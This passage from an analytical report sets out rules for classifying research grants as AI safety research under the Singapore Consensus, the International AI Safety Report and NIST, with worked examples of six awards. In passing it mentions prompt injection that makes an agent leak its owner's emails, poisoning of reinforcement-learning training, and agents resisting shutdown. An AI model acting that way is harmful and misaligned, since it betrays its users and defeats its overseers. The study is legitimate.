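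The contrast in wording is the best of these arguments, but it isn't decisive. The word "particular" suggests that other safety risks exist away from the frontier, and the same harm can be both a safety concern and a privacy concern. For example, the 2026 edition lists non-consensual intimate imagery as a harm, while the 2025 edition also counted it as an attack on privacy. The title is weaker evidence, since the previous edition had the same title and covered both fairness and privacy.

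The last argument is right about coding. An analyst who chooses the 2026 Report has to apply its list and leave out of the total any grant that matches no listed risk or safeguard. But the codebook should give the reason as "not covered by the 2026 Report", because "not safety research" would attribute to the Report a judgement it doesn't make. If the analyst publishes a $40 million total and has left out $15 million of fairness grants for this reason, readers can then see that the exclusion depends on the choice of edition.

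Some fairness and privacy grants still qualify under the 2026 edition because of the harm they address. A project to stop criminals from using AI to blackmail people with fake intimate images addresses a listed risk, as does one to stop AI-assisted theft of medical records. The Malawi project qualifies as reliability research if the team studies when and why the model fails. Differential privacy for a model trained on hospital data doesn't qualify merely because a thief might otherwise extract the data, since almost all privacy research would qualify on such a remote connection.

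### What the Consensus leaves out

Unlike the 2026 Report, the Consensus doesn't explain its treatment of fairness and privacy. Its scope statements exclude other kinds of research but mention neither.

The omission is probably deliberate. Song and colleagues pair the three chapters of the 2025 Consensus with the 2025 Report's sections on risk assessment, training more trustworthy models, and monitoring and intervention. The Report's next section covers technical methods for privacy, and they pair no chapter with it. The contributors who drafted the Consensus must have known about that section.

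But this doesn't show why they left it out. They may have thought that privacy research was already well established, or that other problems were more urgent, so even a deliberate omission is weaker evidence than an exclusion. A coder should therefore check whether a fairness or privacy grant does something the Consensus recommends under another heading.

### Measuring inequality and loss of privacy

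Fairness and privacy projects most clearly qualify as safety research when they are field tests. Both editions include inequality and privacy among the effects of AI that researchers should measure in the real world. A study of whether an AI tutor widens the gap between rich and poor schools qualifies, as does one that measures how often office workers paste confidential records into a chatbot. The 2026 edition also calls for tests of safety properties in many languages, so a study of whether a chatbot's safeguards work as well in Hindi as in English could qualify.

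These passages cover only measurement. A team that measures how an AI hiring assistant affects disabled applicants qualifies, but a second team that reduces the harm would have to qualify under another heading. This is awkward because people usually measure a harm in order to reduce it, so an analyst might reasonably want to admit the second team too.

But the same list also includes education, labour and market concentration. If every remedy for a listed effect counted as safety research, the total could include teacher training and competition policy. Even counting only technical remedies would bring in nearly all debiasing and privacy research on general-purpose AI, which would in effect add two headings to the Consensus. It seems better to keep the limit and publish the value of the excluded remedies separately.

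### Disagreement about how AI should behave

Fairness research can also qualify as work on specification. Song and colleagues think nobody can fully resolve disagreement about how AI should behave, but they recommend research on accepted ways of managing it, such as methods modelled on voting. The 2026 edition calls this pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI respect a range of views.

A team might ask members of several religious communities how a chatbot should answer questions about marriage, and then develop a method for combining their answers. That project fits the heading, but a project to make the chatbot equally accurate about each community's history doesn't, because the date of a historical event isn't a matter of preference. The history project could still count as research on truthfulness if the team studies which false claims the chatbot makes.

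Both editions also recommend studying how specifications can respect the law, and Song and colleagues (2025) ask how developers can ensure that autonomous systems learn to follow it. Many countries have laws on discrimination and data protection, so more fairness and privacy grants qualify under this recommendation than its general wording suggests. In the earlier example of the bank that adapts a language model to score loans, a grant to develop a method for making such models follow discrimination law would count as safety research. A grant to apply a standard debiasing tool so that the bank passes its next audit would not, because it would produce no new method. A comparison of discrimination laws in five countries is policy research, which both editions exclude.

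In its discussion of pluralism, the 2026 Consensus directly mentions bias as a social problem only once, when it warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing viewpoints distracts from deeper problems of "systematic biases and social power dynamics". The warning treats those problems as serious but doesn't make them a research priority. If anything, it implies that the recommended technical methods can't solve them. A grant to test whether a pluralistic method reduces bias or merely hides it would count as safety research because it evaluates the method, but even an informative history of racial exclusion in the technology industry would not.

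Searching the text for "bias" is a poor way to find these passages, because the word also has a technical meaning. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues refer to a model's "weights and/or biases", where "biases" are numbers inside a neural network, unrelated to discrimination.

### Privacy as a condition on monitoring

Elsewhere, the Consensus treats privacy as a constraint on other safety work. Song and colleagues call privacy preservation a key challenge in tracing how people use AI. For example, a company might want to know how many users ask its chatbot about self-harm without letting employees read individual conversations. A grant to make that possible removes an obstacle to monitoring, so it counts as safety research under both editions.

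A grant to hide all conversations from the company might protect privacy better, but it doesn't count under this passage and could make misuse harder to detect. Bengio notes that a safety measure can also threaten privacy, since someone could misuse watermarks on AI-generated content to identify and track users. Privacy research can therefore help or hinder a safety measure, so the coder needs to check what the team wants to make possible.

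The 2026 edition extends this reasoning to hardware. It recommends mechanisms that let a developer prove what is running on its chips without revealing the details, and mentions confidential computing as one way to do this. The 2025 Report lists the same technology for protecting personal data. Under the 2026 Consensus, a grant for confidential computing counts as safety research if it is meant to verify an international agreement, but needs some other justification if it is meant to keep patients' chats secret.

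Two more kinds of privacy research qualify in 2026 under other categories. The Consensus recommends removing models' ability to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. It also recommends defences against prompt injection, which an attacker can use to make an AI agent send out its owner's private emails. Even if an abstract describes the project as privacy research, the coder can place the first kind under hazardous capabilities and the second under security.

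The table applies these passages to projects on general-purpose AI.

| Project | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure whether AI tutors widen the gap between schools | Yes, field tests | Yes, field tests |
| Combine conflicting views on how a chatbot should answer | Yes, competing preferences | Yes, pluralistic alignment |
| Develop a way to make hiring agents follow discrimination law | Yes, legal alignment | Yes, legal alignment |
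| Edit a model's internals to remove a stereotype about nurses | Yes, model editing | Probably, model editing |
| Rebalance training images to reduce stereotypes | No clear heading | No clear heading |
| Count risky chatbot uses without exposing conversations | Yes, usage tracing | Yes, usage tracing |
| Stop an open-weight model from making sexual images of real people | Probably, hazardous capabilities | Yes, named explicitly |
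| Train a medical chatbot with differential privacy | No clear heading | No clear heading |
| Build a dashboard for deleting personal data | No clear heading | No clear heading |

Both projects on stereotypes aim to reduce them, but only the one that edits the model uses a method the Singapore Consensus recommends. The 2025 edition recommends targeted model editing to correct unwanted tendencies, which plausibly include stereotypes. The 2026 edition has no separate section on editing but still lists it among the methods for designing a system that meets its specification. Neither edition recommends the other project's method, rebalancing data to reduce stereotypes, though both discuss filtering harmful material from training data.

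The 2026 examples in that discussion are sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons, which developers can remove from the data altogether. Rebalancing data to reduce stereotypes instead keeps the pictures of nurses and changes how many of them show men. An analyst who called stereotypes harmful material and treated rebalancing like removal would have little reason to reject any other work on representative data, including most of the debiasing research for which the contributors wrote no heading.

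## Turning the documents into coding rules

The table gives the rules for each component. "In" means ordinary research on the component counts as safety research once a grant passes the scope test. "Conditional" means the project must also meet a condition, such as predicting failures rather than only making them rarer. "Out" means the grant counts only if the project does something the document covers under another component.

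| Component | NIST, broad reading | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Robustness to natural variation | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Robustness to attack | In | In | In | In | In |
| Security of AI infrastructure | In | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
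| Mechanistic interpretability | In | In | In | In | In |
| Explainability | In | In | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Transparency and accountability | In | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Fairness | In | Conditional | Conditional | In | Out |
| Privacy | In | Conditional | Conditional | In | Out |

Under the narrow NIST reading every cell would be conditional, because the project must itself work on preventing danger.

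Only explainability, fairness and privacy change between editions. Reliability and robustness to natural variation are conditional in every column, so the coder has to judge those grants one by one whichever document they use.

### Recording facts before verdicts

It is better to record facts about each project, such as which system it studies and what the team will produce, and to get the verdict of "safety" or "not safety" from a lookup table like the one above. If coders recorded only the verdict, somebody would have to read every abstract again if the analyst later switched to another document or edition.

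British health funders share a coding scheme that is a good model for classifying AI grants. Individual funders could once say how much they spent on cancer research, but their definitions, methods and timescales differed, according to *Health research*, a web page from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. The Health Research Classification System, designed in 2004, gave them a common scheme. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) uses it to code each award separately by disease or area of health, which has 21 categories, and by type of research, which has 48 codes. An AI codebook can likewise code the kind of system separately from the component, so that changing the scope test doesn't affect the component codes.

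Suppose a university receives $1.2 million for "Secure and fair AI agents for housing offices". The agents run on a general-purpose language model and rank applications for public housing. The team will develop defences against applicants who hide instructions in their documents, measure whether the agents rank some ethnic groups lower than others, and make the agents run on cheaper hardware. The coder would take five steps:

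1. Divide the project into strands, and record for each one the AI system, the harm (if the abstract names one) and what the team will produce. These facts feed the scope test. A closing promise to "consider ethical implications" isn't a strand, because it describes no work.
2. Write the main aim in one sentence. Here it is to stop hidden instructions from manipulating the agents, since most of the abstract describes that work.
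3. Give each strand one component. The defences are robustness to attack, the measurement is fairness, and the cheaper hardware has no component.
4. Add secondary tags for anything the analyst may want to report separately.
5. Divide the money by a rule that the analyst chose before coding began.

The second step has a precedent in work on research papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, wrote its own definition of AI safety research in order to count papers. A paper's main subject has to fit the definition, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise irrelevant paper isn't enough.

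ETO's definition also shows that a sensible rule can differ greatly from all three documents. It covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It ordinarily includes explainability and unwanted bias, excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning, and isn't limited to general-purpose AI. Debiasing a bank's narrow credit-scoring model would therefore count for ETO but fail the Consensus's scope test. ETO's coders assume that a paper doesn't qualify if its relevance is unclear. This is quick, but it lowers the count without showing by how much, so the "unclear" code suits a spending total better.

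The analyst assigns no money to secondary tags, and one grant can have several. Useful tags include "severe risk from advanced AI", "narrow, possible transfer" and "not covered by the 2026 Report". With these tags, the analyst can publish separate lines for different readers without counting any dollar twice.

### Safety research that fits none of the components

The components come from lists of properties that people want AI to have, and much safety research isn't about any of them. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Robustness (10 papers) and mechanistic interpretability (19) match rows of the table. The other 51 papers (about 64%) mostly don't, although the three on honesty could go under reliability. The 51 papers cover topics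 such as training models with better human feedback, testing for dangerous capabilities, and tendencies to seek power.

A codebook with only nine components has no place for a study of whether an AI agent resists shutdown, although both the Consensus and the Report cover loss of control. Grants from trustworthy-AI programmes probably contain less of such work than company papers do, but the codebook still needs a tenth category, "other safety research". The coder should write the matching Consensus heading or Report risk beside each grant in that category.

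Without that note, the "other" category can fill up with grants nobody can describe. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?* reports that many health grants are placed in a "Generic Health Relevance" category because they don't fit elsewhere. If a tenth of the money ends up in "other", the analyst should look for a missing component.

### Splitting the money

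The housing grant has three strands, and one of them never qualifies as safety research. Suppose the university's budget gives 50% to the defences, 10% to the fairness measurement and 40% to the cheaper hardware. The amount that counts as safety research then depends on both the document and the splitting rule.

| Rule | NIST (broad), both editions of the Consensus, 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
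| Everything to the main category | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Equal shares | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Stated shares | $720,000 | $600,000 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it doesn't show the difference between editions. The 2026 Report doesn't cover the fairness strand, but the total stays the same because fairness isn't the main aim. Over many grants, some errors will cancel out because the rule counts too much of some grants and too little of others. They won't cancel out if safety is usually a minor strand, which is plausible in a programme full of applied projects.

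The British practice is to split a project's funding equally among its category codes. According to *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, a health project with four codes counts as 25% under each, regardless of how relevant each code is to the project. The advantage is that two coders who agree on the codes will always agree on how to divide the money.

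If a grant is split equally among its codes, the amount counted as safety research depends on how finely the codebook divides the work. Suppose a $600,000 project develops attacks on a language model, trains the model to resist them, and builds a sales tool. The safety share is half, or $300,000, if attacks and defences share one code, and two-thirds, or $400,000, if they have separate codes. Splitting the grant by strands of work has a similar weakness, because applicants who describe their safety work in more detail will seem to have more strands of it. The codebook should therefore define when two strands are separate, for example when each produces its own result.

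Stated shares are the most accurate, but public records rarely include them. Aid donors use the OECD's Rio markers to track spending on goals such as limiting climate change. Instead of assigning percentages, they mark each goal as a project's principal objective, a significant objective, or not an objective. The same scale would suit short grant abstracts, because a coder can often tell a main aim from a side aim even when they can't tell a 20% share from a 40% share. The analyst could then report one total for principal objectives and a larger one that adds significant objectives, though the larger total would include a lot of money for other work.

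For most grant databases, equal shares seem the best basis for the headline figure, with the main-category total next to it. If the two figures differ widely, it would be worth asking the funder for the budgets of the largest mixed grants.

### Overlap between areas and overlap at the boundary

Coding grants by the 2025 Consensus's areas is slightly tricky because the area can depend on what counts as the system. A diagram caption puts a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons in Area 2 if the system is the language model, and in Area 1 if the system includes the filter.

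These numbers don't fit the definitions in the same document, where Area 1 is risk assessment, Area 2 is development and Area 3 is control. By those definitions, a filter that blocks questions belongs to development if it is part of the system and to control if it watches the system from outside. The caption introduces the example to illustrate overlap between Areas 2 and 3, so both numbers are probably one too low. A coder who copied them would record some filter research as risk assessment.

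Even with the numbers corrected, the filter could be coded under either development or control. The glossary says an AI system can include content filters, which favours development, but the chapter on control lists filters among its monitoring tools. The codebook can settle this with an arbitrary rule, such as "filters go under control", because nothing important depends on the answer.

Suppose a funder has spent $2 million on filters and another $2 million on making language models answer questions more accurately. Recoding the filters from development to control changes the spending recorded for each area but not the safety total. The accuracy work could be coded as truthfulness research, which the Consensus recommends, or as ordinary capability research, which it excludes, so the coder's decision changes the safety total by $2 million.

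Some differences between editions only change which area a grant is counted under. Bengio and colleagues moved user monitoring from control to societal resilience in the 2026 edition. An analyst who switched editions would see spending on control fall and spending on resilience rise, even though no funder had changed anything. By contrast, explainability no longer has its own paragraph, and that change can remove a grant from the safety research total.

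Coders have limited time, so they should spend it on grants that may or may not be safety research, and a second coder should review those grants. When a grant is clearly safety research but fits several categories, the coder can choose the best fit, as Delaney and colleagues did for papers.

### Safetywashing as a coding rule

Bengio and colleagues' warning about safetywashing applies to the boundary between safety and capability research. It is sensible advice for a funder choosing between proposals. But as a coding rule, it would require the coder to judge a project's net value for safety from a few paragraphs, when even experts with the full proposal could easily disagree.

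Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a good test of a coding rule. Delaney and colleagues note that it began as a safety technique but also makes AI systems more helpful to users. They add that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A strict coder might decide that further work on human feedback mostly improves products, and exclude it. That category has 31 of the 80 papers in the Delaney data, so excluding it would leave 49.

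The rule would also conflict with its source, the Singapore Consensus. The warning is about techniques for overseeing highly capable systems, but the same section sets out research priorities for improving one of those groups of techniques, scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. A coder who rejected oversight grants as safetywashing would be rejecting research that the Consensus lists as a priority.

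A rule about observable features would be easier to apply. For example, ETO treats a paper as less likely to be safety research if it presents gains on performance benchmarks as critical evidence of its value. This works less well for grants because the team has no results yet. The coder can look at the planned evaluation instead, as with truthfulness.

When a safety grant's abstract also promises better general performance, it is better to keep the grant in the total and add a secondary tag, "also advances capability". If $18 million of a $50 million total has this tag, a reader who suspects safetywashing can subtract it to get the strictest total, $32 million. Two coders can check the tag against the abstract because it records what the applicants promised, not the project's net effect.

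### Measuring agreement between coders

Before anyone codes the full set of grants, two people should code the same sample independently. Suppose they code 100 grants with these results:

| | Second coder: safety | Second coder: not safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: safety | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: not safety | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 80 grants, but they would agree on some of them by chance. Each coder labels 40% of the grants safety research. If both assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on "safety" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of grants and on "not safety" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, or 52% in all.

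Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the coders closed:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". When the coding will determine a funding total, a kappa of 0.58 is a reason to discuss the 20 disagreements and rewrite the rules that led to them before continuing.

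Correcting for chance agreement matters most when safety grants are rare. Suppose two coders each label 100 grants. They agree that one is safety research and 89 are not, and each labels five of the remaining ten as safety research when the other does not. They agree on 90% of the grants, but two coders who each label 6% of grants as safety research would agree on about 88.7% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. The exercise is meant to find safety grants, and the coders agree on only one of the 11 that either of them labeled as safety research.

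Earlier work labelling research papers suggests that high agreement will be hard to reach. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff labelled 2,806 articles as relevant or not relevant to AI safety, and other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO gives no kappa, but it would be 0.50 if both groups had marked half of the articles as relevant, and about 0.22 if both had marked a fifth. ETO had already refined its definition over several rounds of trial coding, so careless drafting probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

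An analyst should report two kappas, one for whether a grant is safety research and one for which component it has. A low kappa for the second doesn't make the total less reliable. Neither kappa weights grants by size, so one disagreement over a $20 million centre can affect the total more than 50 disagreements over small fellowships. Two people should therefore code all of the largest grants, even if agreement in the sample is high.

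### How false positives inflate a total

An analyst with thousands of grants to code will probably use software for the first pass. Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly overcount safety research, because most grants aren't safety research and any of those could be a false positive.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 grants (5%) are safety research. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of them, or 45 on average. With a specificity of 95%, it correctly leaves out 95% of the other 950 grants but flags the remaining 5%, or 47.5 on average. In total it flags 92.5 grants, nearly double the true number, and more than half of them are mistakes.

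If the analyst knows the two error rates, a standard formula recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, or 50 grants. This result depends heavily on the specificity, which the analyst has to estimate from a sample. With the same 92.5 flagged grants, the estimate would be about 39 true safety grants at a specificity of 94% and about 61 at 96%. The formula also counts grants, not dollars. Applying it to money assumes that misclassified grants are the same size, on average, as correctly classified ones.

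When the classifier flags only a small number of grants, reading them all is better than statistically adjusting the count for its errors. Two people could check 93 abstracts in a day or two and remove nearly all the false positives. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged grants to estimate how many the classifier missed, but a small sample would give a poor estimate because only about 5 of the 907 unflagged grants are safety research.

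The developers of ETO's classifier, for example, combined 83 rough rules, mostly based on keywords and publication dates, and trained a model on the resulting labels. In testing, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the relevant articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and warns that the model sometimes produces false positives. If the test results held for this whole set, the actual number of relevant articles would be about 41,000, because the model would miss nearly as many relevant articles as it wrongly included.

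They may not hold, because precision depends on how common the subject is and ETO's hand-labelled set included articles from safety-related conferences and workshops. The imaginary classifier above has a precision of about 95% when half of the grants are safety research but 49% when only 5% are. An analyst should measure a classifier's errors on a random sample of the grants it will code, not on a sample chosen to contain plenty of safety research.

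Mistakes can also happen before classification. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* records that the first version of the study had 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues later found that problems in their code had wrongly excluded some, and the corrected total was 80, 31% more. Measuring agreement between coders would not have revealed the error, because they never saw the excluded papers.

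### Language models as coders

Language models can now read every abstract, which makes keyword rules less necessary. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) had a Google model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. For the topic of developing language models, 88% of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found every relevant paper in the test sample. For chip design and fabrication, 86% of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found 73% of the relevant ones.

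These subjects are probably easier to classify than safety, because a paper on chip fabrication usually states its topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) describes a project that used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, 2,328 of which (4.2%) it assigned to AI safety. The project published its prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, which is more than most human coders provide, but it gives no figure for agreement with human readers. That figure matters a lot at this scale, because if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the roughly 53,000 other papers, it would have made about 530 mistakes, or 23% of the reported safety papers.

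The 4.2% also depends on the project's definition. The project put truthfulness, reliability and explainability in one separate class and ethics and fairness in another, so some papers outside its safety count would qualify as safety research under the Consensus. Its safety count also includes 26 papers on policy and governance, most of which the Consensus would exclude. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) drew on 9,439 papers about generative AI and counted safety and reliability research together. A paper on reducing false statements could therefore count as safety research in that dataset but not in the project's, even if coders applied both definitions correctly.

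A language model is a reasonable first coder for grants. The analyst should ask it the factual questions in the codebook (which system, what the team will produce) and not "Is this AI safety research?", because it may answer that using a definition it learned in training. The analyst can then check its answers against the sample that two people have coded by calculating kappa between the model and each person.

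### If funders used the documents themselves

Nearly all British biomedical funders classify their own awards with the health classification system, according to Dimensions. No AI safety document is used that widely, so outside analysts have to classify the grants, and the people who have counted safety papers mostly wrote their own categories. Delaney and colleagues based theirs on earlier research agendas and conversations with experts. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* comes closest to using a common standard. It took three categories (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) from three documents summarising progress in the field. CSET then looked for groups of papers that cite one another, but that method can't classify new grants because they have no citations yet.

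If a funder cited one of the three documents in a call for proposals, the citation would be useful but limited evidence. It would show what applicants had to promise, but some would promise it without changing their plans much.

Funders could ask grant winners to choose a Consensus heading for each strand of their project and state its share of the budget, since public records don't give these shares. They should ask after making the award, when the answer can no longer affect who gets the money.

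### Keeping a series comparable when an edition changes

The Consensus and the Report have each had two editions in two years, and NIST is revising its framework. A spending series that always used the newest edition would mix changes in spending with changes in the coding rules.

The usual way to compare totals coded under different editions is to code at least one year under both. Suppose an analyst finds $40 million of safety research among the 2025 grants under the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and $30 million under the 2026 edition, a ratio of 0.75. If the 2019 total was $20 million under the 2025 edition, multiplying it by 0.75 gives an estimate of $15 million under the 2026 edition.

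The $15 million estimate for 2019 assumes that the mix of grants was the same in both years. If half of the 2019 money went to fairness projects that the 2026 edition doesn't cover, the correct figure is $10 million, and funding has since tripled to $30 million rather than doubled.

It is therefore better to recode the earlier years. If the codebook records facts, the analyst can do this easily by changing the lookup table and recalculating every year at once. The analyst has to keep the records of rejected grants, since a new edition may bring some of them into scope, as the 2026 Consensus does with research on AI literacy. The coders also have to record details that matter only under some editions, such as whether an explanation is meant to help people oversee a system.

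UKRI (2021) is a British precedent for recoding. It set out to measure how much research addressed the prevention of disease, including its social and environmental causes, which the existing health codes weren't designed to analyse in detail. UKRI applied a new coding system to a set of awards from 2018 and found 1,156 on primary prevention. Because it kept the old codes too, it could still sort these awards by the old disease categories.

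Changing the coder can also make a series inconsistent. British funders assigned the health categories by hand until 2018, when they were replaced in this task by software that uses public titles and abstracts. *UK Health Research Analysis 2018* (2020) describes the change in an appendix. An analyst who replaces one language model with another should run the new model on the old grants, even if the prompt and the edition stay the same.

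Old codes can also become ambiguous when a source is renumbered. CSET gave every cluster a new number when it updated its map of research papers in August 2021, so the numbers in its earlier publications no longer match the map. A dataset that records only "Consensus, section 3.2" could have the same problem, because that section covers monitoring the AI ecosystem in the 2025 edition and controlling highly capable systems in the 2026 edition. Each code should include the edition and the heading, and each published total should include the document, the edition and the splitting rule, for example "AI safety research, 2026 Singapore Consensus, equal shares".

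## Six awards coded under each document

Applying the rules to six real awards shows how much a total can depend on the choice of document. The awards fund research on robots and cars that move among people, attacks on self-driving vehicles, face recognition, treatment for patients at risk of seizures, AI models that memorise private data, and rare failures of language models. Four come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs a government-funded programme on AI safety.

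Each award is coded under the narrow and broad readings of the NIST framework, both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore Consensus. The codings apply the codebook from the previous section and are not official interpretations of the three documents. A careful second coder would probably disagree with a few of the codings.

### Two awards on vehicles

NSF's *Characterizing the Safety Landscape* is a $652,065 award to help robots and self-driving vehicles "navigate safely around humans". Its fund code suggests the money comes from the 2025 budget. According to the abstract, social behaviour and context make safety hard to assess in places shared with people. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a friend.

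The award qualifies as safety research under the narrow NIST reading, which counts only work on preventing danger to life, health, property or the environment. The project's stated purpose is to prevent cars from endangering pedestrians by misjudging them. The award therefore also qualifies under the broad reading, which counts work on any of the seven NIST characteristics.

The award fails under the other four rules because the project description mentions no general-purpose AI. The exclusion is clearest under the 2026 Consensus, which gives self-driving cars as an example of what is out of scope. For the 2025 Consensus and both editions of the Report, the coder has to rely on the definition of general-purpose AI.

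A second coder could reasonably write "unclear" for the Report, because the 2026 edition lists some robotics and navigation systems as examples of general-purpose AI, and a warehouse robot might run on one. The 2025 Consensus leaves even more room for disagreement. It focuses only "primarily" on general-purpose AI, so a coder who read that word broadly could include the award.

NSF's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the University of Notre Dame $594,777 to study attacks on machines such as autonomous vehicles. These vehicles learn from rewards and penalties, a method called reinforcement learning. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the system may do, such as never passing within a metre of a cyclist. But an attacker who can tamper with the training might train the car to ignore the limit. The team will look for such weaknesses and,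 according to NSF, develop tools that detect and diagnose them in real time.

This award is harder to code under the narrow NIST reading. NIST lists security separately from safety, and the abstract says only that the work will "ultimately" improve safety in transportation. A second coder could call it security research and exclude it. The better argument is for including it, because a hijacked car can kill somebody and the detection tools are meant to prevent that. NIST also gives real-time monitoring as an example of a practical approach to safety. The award passes, but it is a close call.

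Under the broad reading, the award clearly counts as work on NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic. But the scope test comes first, and the award fails it for the same reason as the navigation award. A coder who looked only at the component would count the award under every edition, because the Consensus and the Report both cover robustness to attack in detail.

Both vehicle awards, worth $1,246,842 together, get the secondary tag "narrow, possible transfer". Transfer is more plausible for the security award because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, so a way of detecting corrupted training might work on those models too. Neither award's description mentions a plan to test for transfer, which the codebook requires before a narrow-system grant can enter the main total.

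### Face recognition and seizures

In 2019, NSF and Amazon set up a joint programme called Fairness in AI. Amazon Science's announcement of the 2022 awards describes 13 projects, including one at Michigan State University that received $331,698 for work on face recognition.

The Michigan State team studies representations, the numerical summaries that a neural network makes of its input. A summary of a face may record the person's sex or ethnicity even when the system is only used to check whether two photographs show the same person. Deleting that information can prevent discrimination but may also remove details that help tell people apart. The team plans to find the best possible trade-off in theory, then develop algorithms that come closer to it.

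The award passes the broad NIST reading as fairness research. It fails the narrow reading because the abstract is about discrimination against groups, not danger to anyone's life, health or property. A false match in face recognition could send an innocent person to prison, but the abstract doesn't mention that danger, and a coder who supplied dangers from general knowledge could pass almost any project.

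Coders are most likely to disagree about this award under the 2025 Report. Its chapter on bias includes evidence on facial recognition, so a coder who started there would count the award. However, the award fails the scope test because a face recognition system does only one task. The team could fairly reply that its theory applies to all kinds of representations and that faces are just the test case, but the abstract includes no plan to test the method on a general-purpose model. Under the 2026 Report and both editions of the Consensus, the award would probably fail even with such a plan, because none of them has a heading for this sort of debiasing.

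Duke University received $625,000 from the same programme to help doctors treat critically ill patients at risk of seizures. These seizures may show no outward signs but can severely damage the brain. The researchers will match each patient who received a treatment with similar patients who did not, and compare their outcomes. They will then use short decision trees to identify groups of patients who should receive similar care.

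Doctors will be able to see how the system combined the data, which, according to the abstract, allows "better troubleshooting, uncertainty quantification, and ultimately, trust". For instance, a doctor who found that the system had compared a 75-year-old with kidney failure to healthy 30-year-olds would have good reason to ignore its estimate.

The Duke award passes the broad NIST reading because it is work on explainable and interpretable AI. It fails the narrow reading, though this is a harder call. NIST's definition covers harms such as brain damage, but only when an AI system creates the danger, and here the danger comes from seizures. If treating a disease with AI were enough, most medical AI would count as safety research.

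A second coder could reasonably answer that bad advice from the system would also endanger the patient, and that a transparent method helps the doctor notice it. An award would pass if its abstract proposed testing whether doctors catch more of the system's mistakes. The Duke abstract says only that troubleshooting will be easier, so the award fails the narrow reading.

It also fails under the Consensus and the Report, because the team is building a system for one medical task. It doesn't get the "possible transfer" tag. People can follow a short decision tree because it has few steps, and that advantage won't carry over to a language model with billions of parameters.

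The Duke abstract does not mention discrimination, although a fairness programme funded the award. A coder relying on the programme's name would record it as fairness research. That error would not change this award's results, but it could change those of a similar project on a general-purpose model, because the 2026 Report has no chapter on bias but may still cover explanations that help people oversee a system.

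A third Fairness in AI award would have been a different test of explainability. Amazon Science lists $392,993 for Bowling Green State University to explain the scores that juvenile courts use to predict reoffending. The team will test whether the explanations help young people and officials understand a score, and whether the scores work equally well for boys and girls. All of this work counts under the broad NIST reading. The award fails the narrow reading more clearly than the Duke award does, because the abstract describes unfair and confusing decisions but no physical danger.

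### Memorised data and rare failures

In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten AI safety grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes one of them as research on reducing "the risk of models memorizing private information obtained from training datasets".

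A one-sentence description is enough to code the project under both NIST readings. The project passes the broad reading because it aims to protect privacy, but fails the narrow one because the description mentions no danger to life or health.

Under the 2025 Report, the grant would qualify if the models it studies are general-purpose, because that edition includes memorisation of training data among its privacy risks. The grant description refers only to "models". They are likely general-purpose, since the funder's new projects include work on generative AI, but the codebook requires "unclear" when a deciding fact is missing. The project's first publication would probably show which kind of model it studies.

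The 2026 Report leaves privacy to other assessments, so the grant fails under that edition whatever model the team studies. It also fails under both editions of the Consensus, which have no heading for protecting personal data in a model. Both editions do recommend machine unlearning, but nothing in the grant's description suggests that the team is using it. A second coder might still prefer "unclear" here too, because the team could be, but coders who guessed at methods would have to mark many grants "unclear".

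The sixth award, to a project led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is the only one that clearly concerns general-purpose AI. The project will develop statistical methods for measuring very rare failures in language models. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes it as one of four projects that will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. All four belong to the Alignment Project, an international funding programme led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CIFAR, not AISI, pays for Jiang's project. AISI's announcement of the programme's first 60 grants gives no amounts for individual projects.

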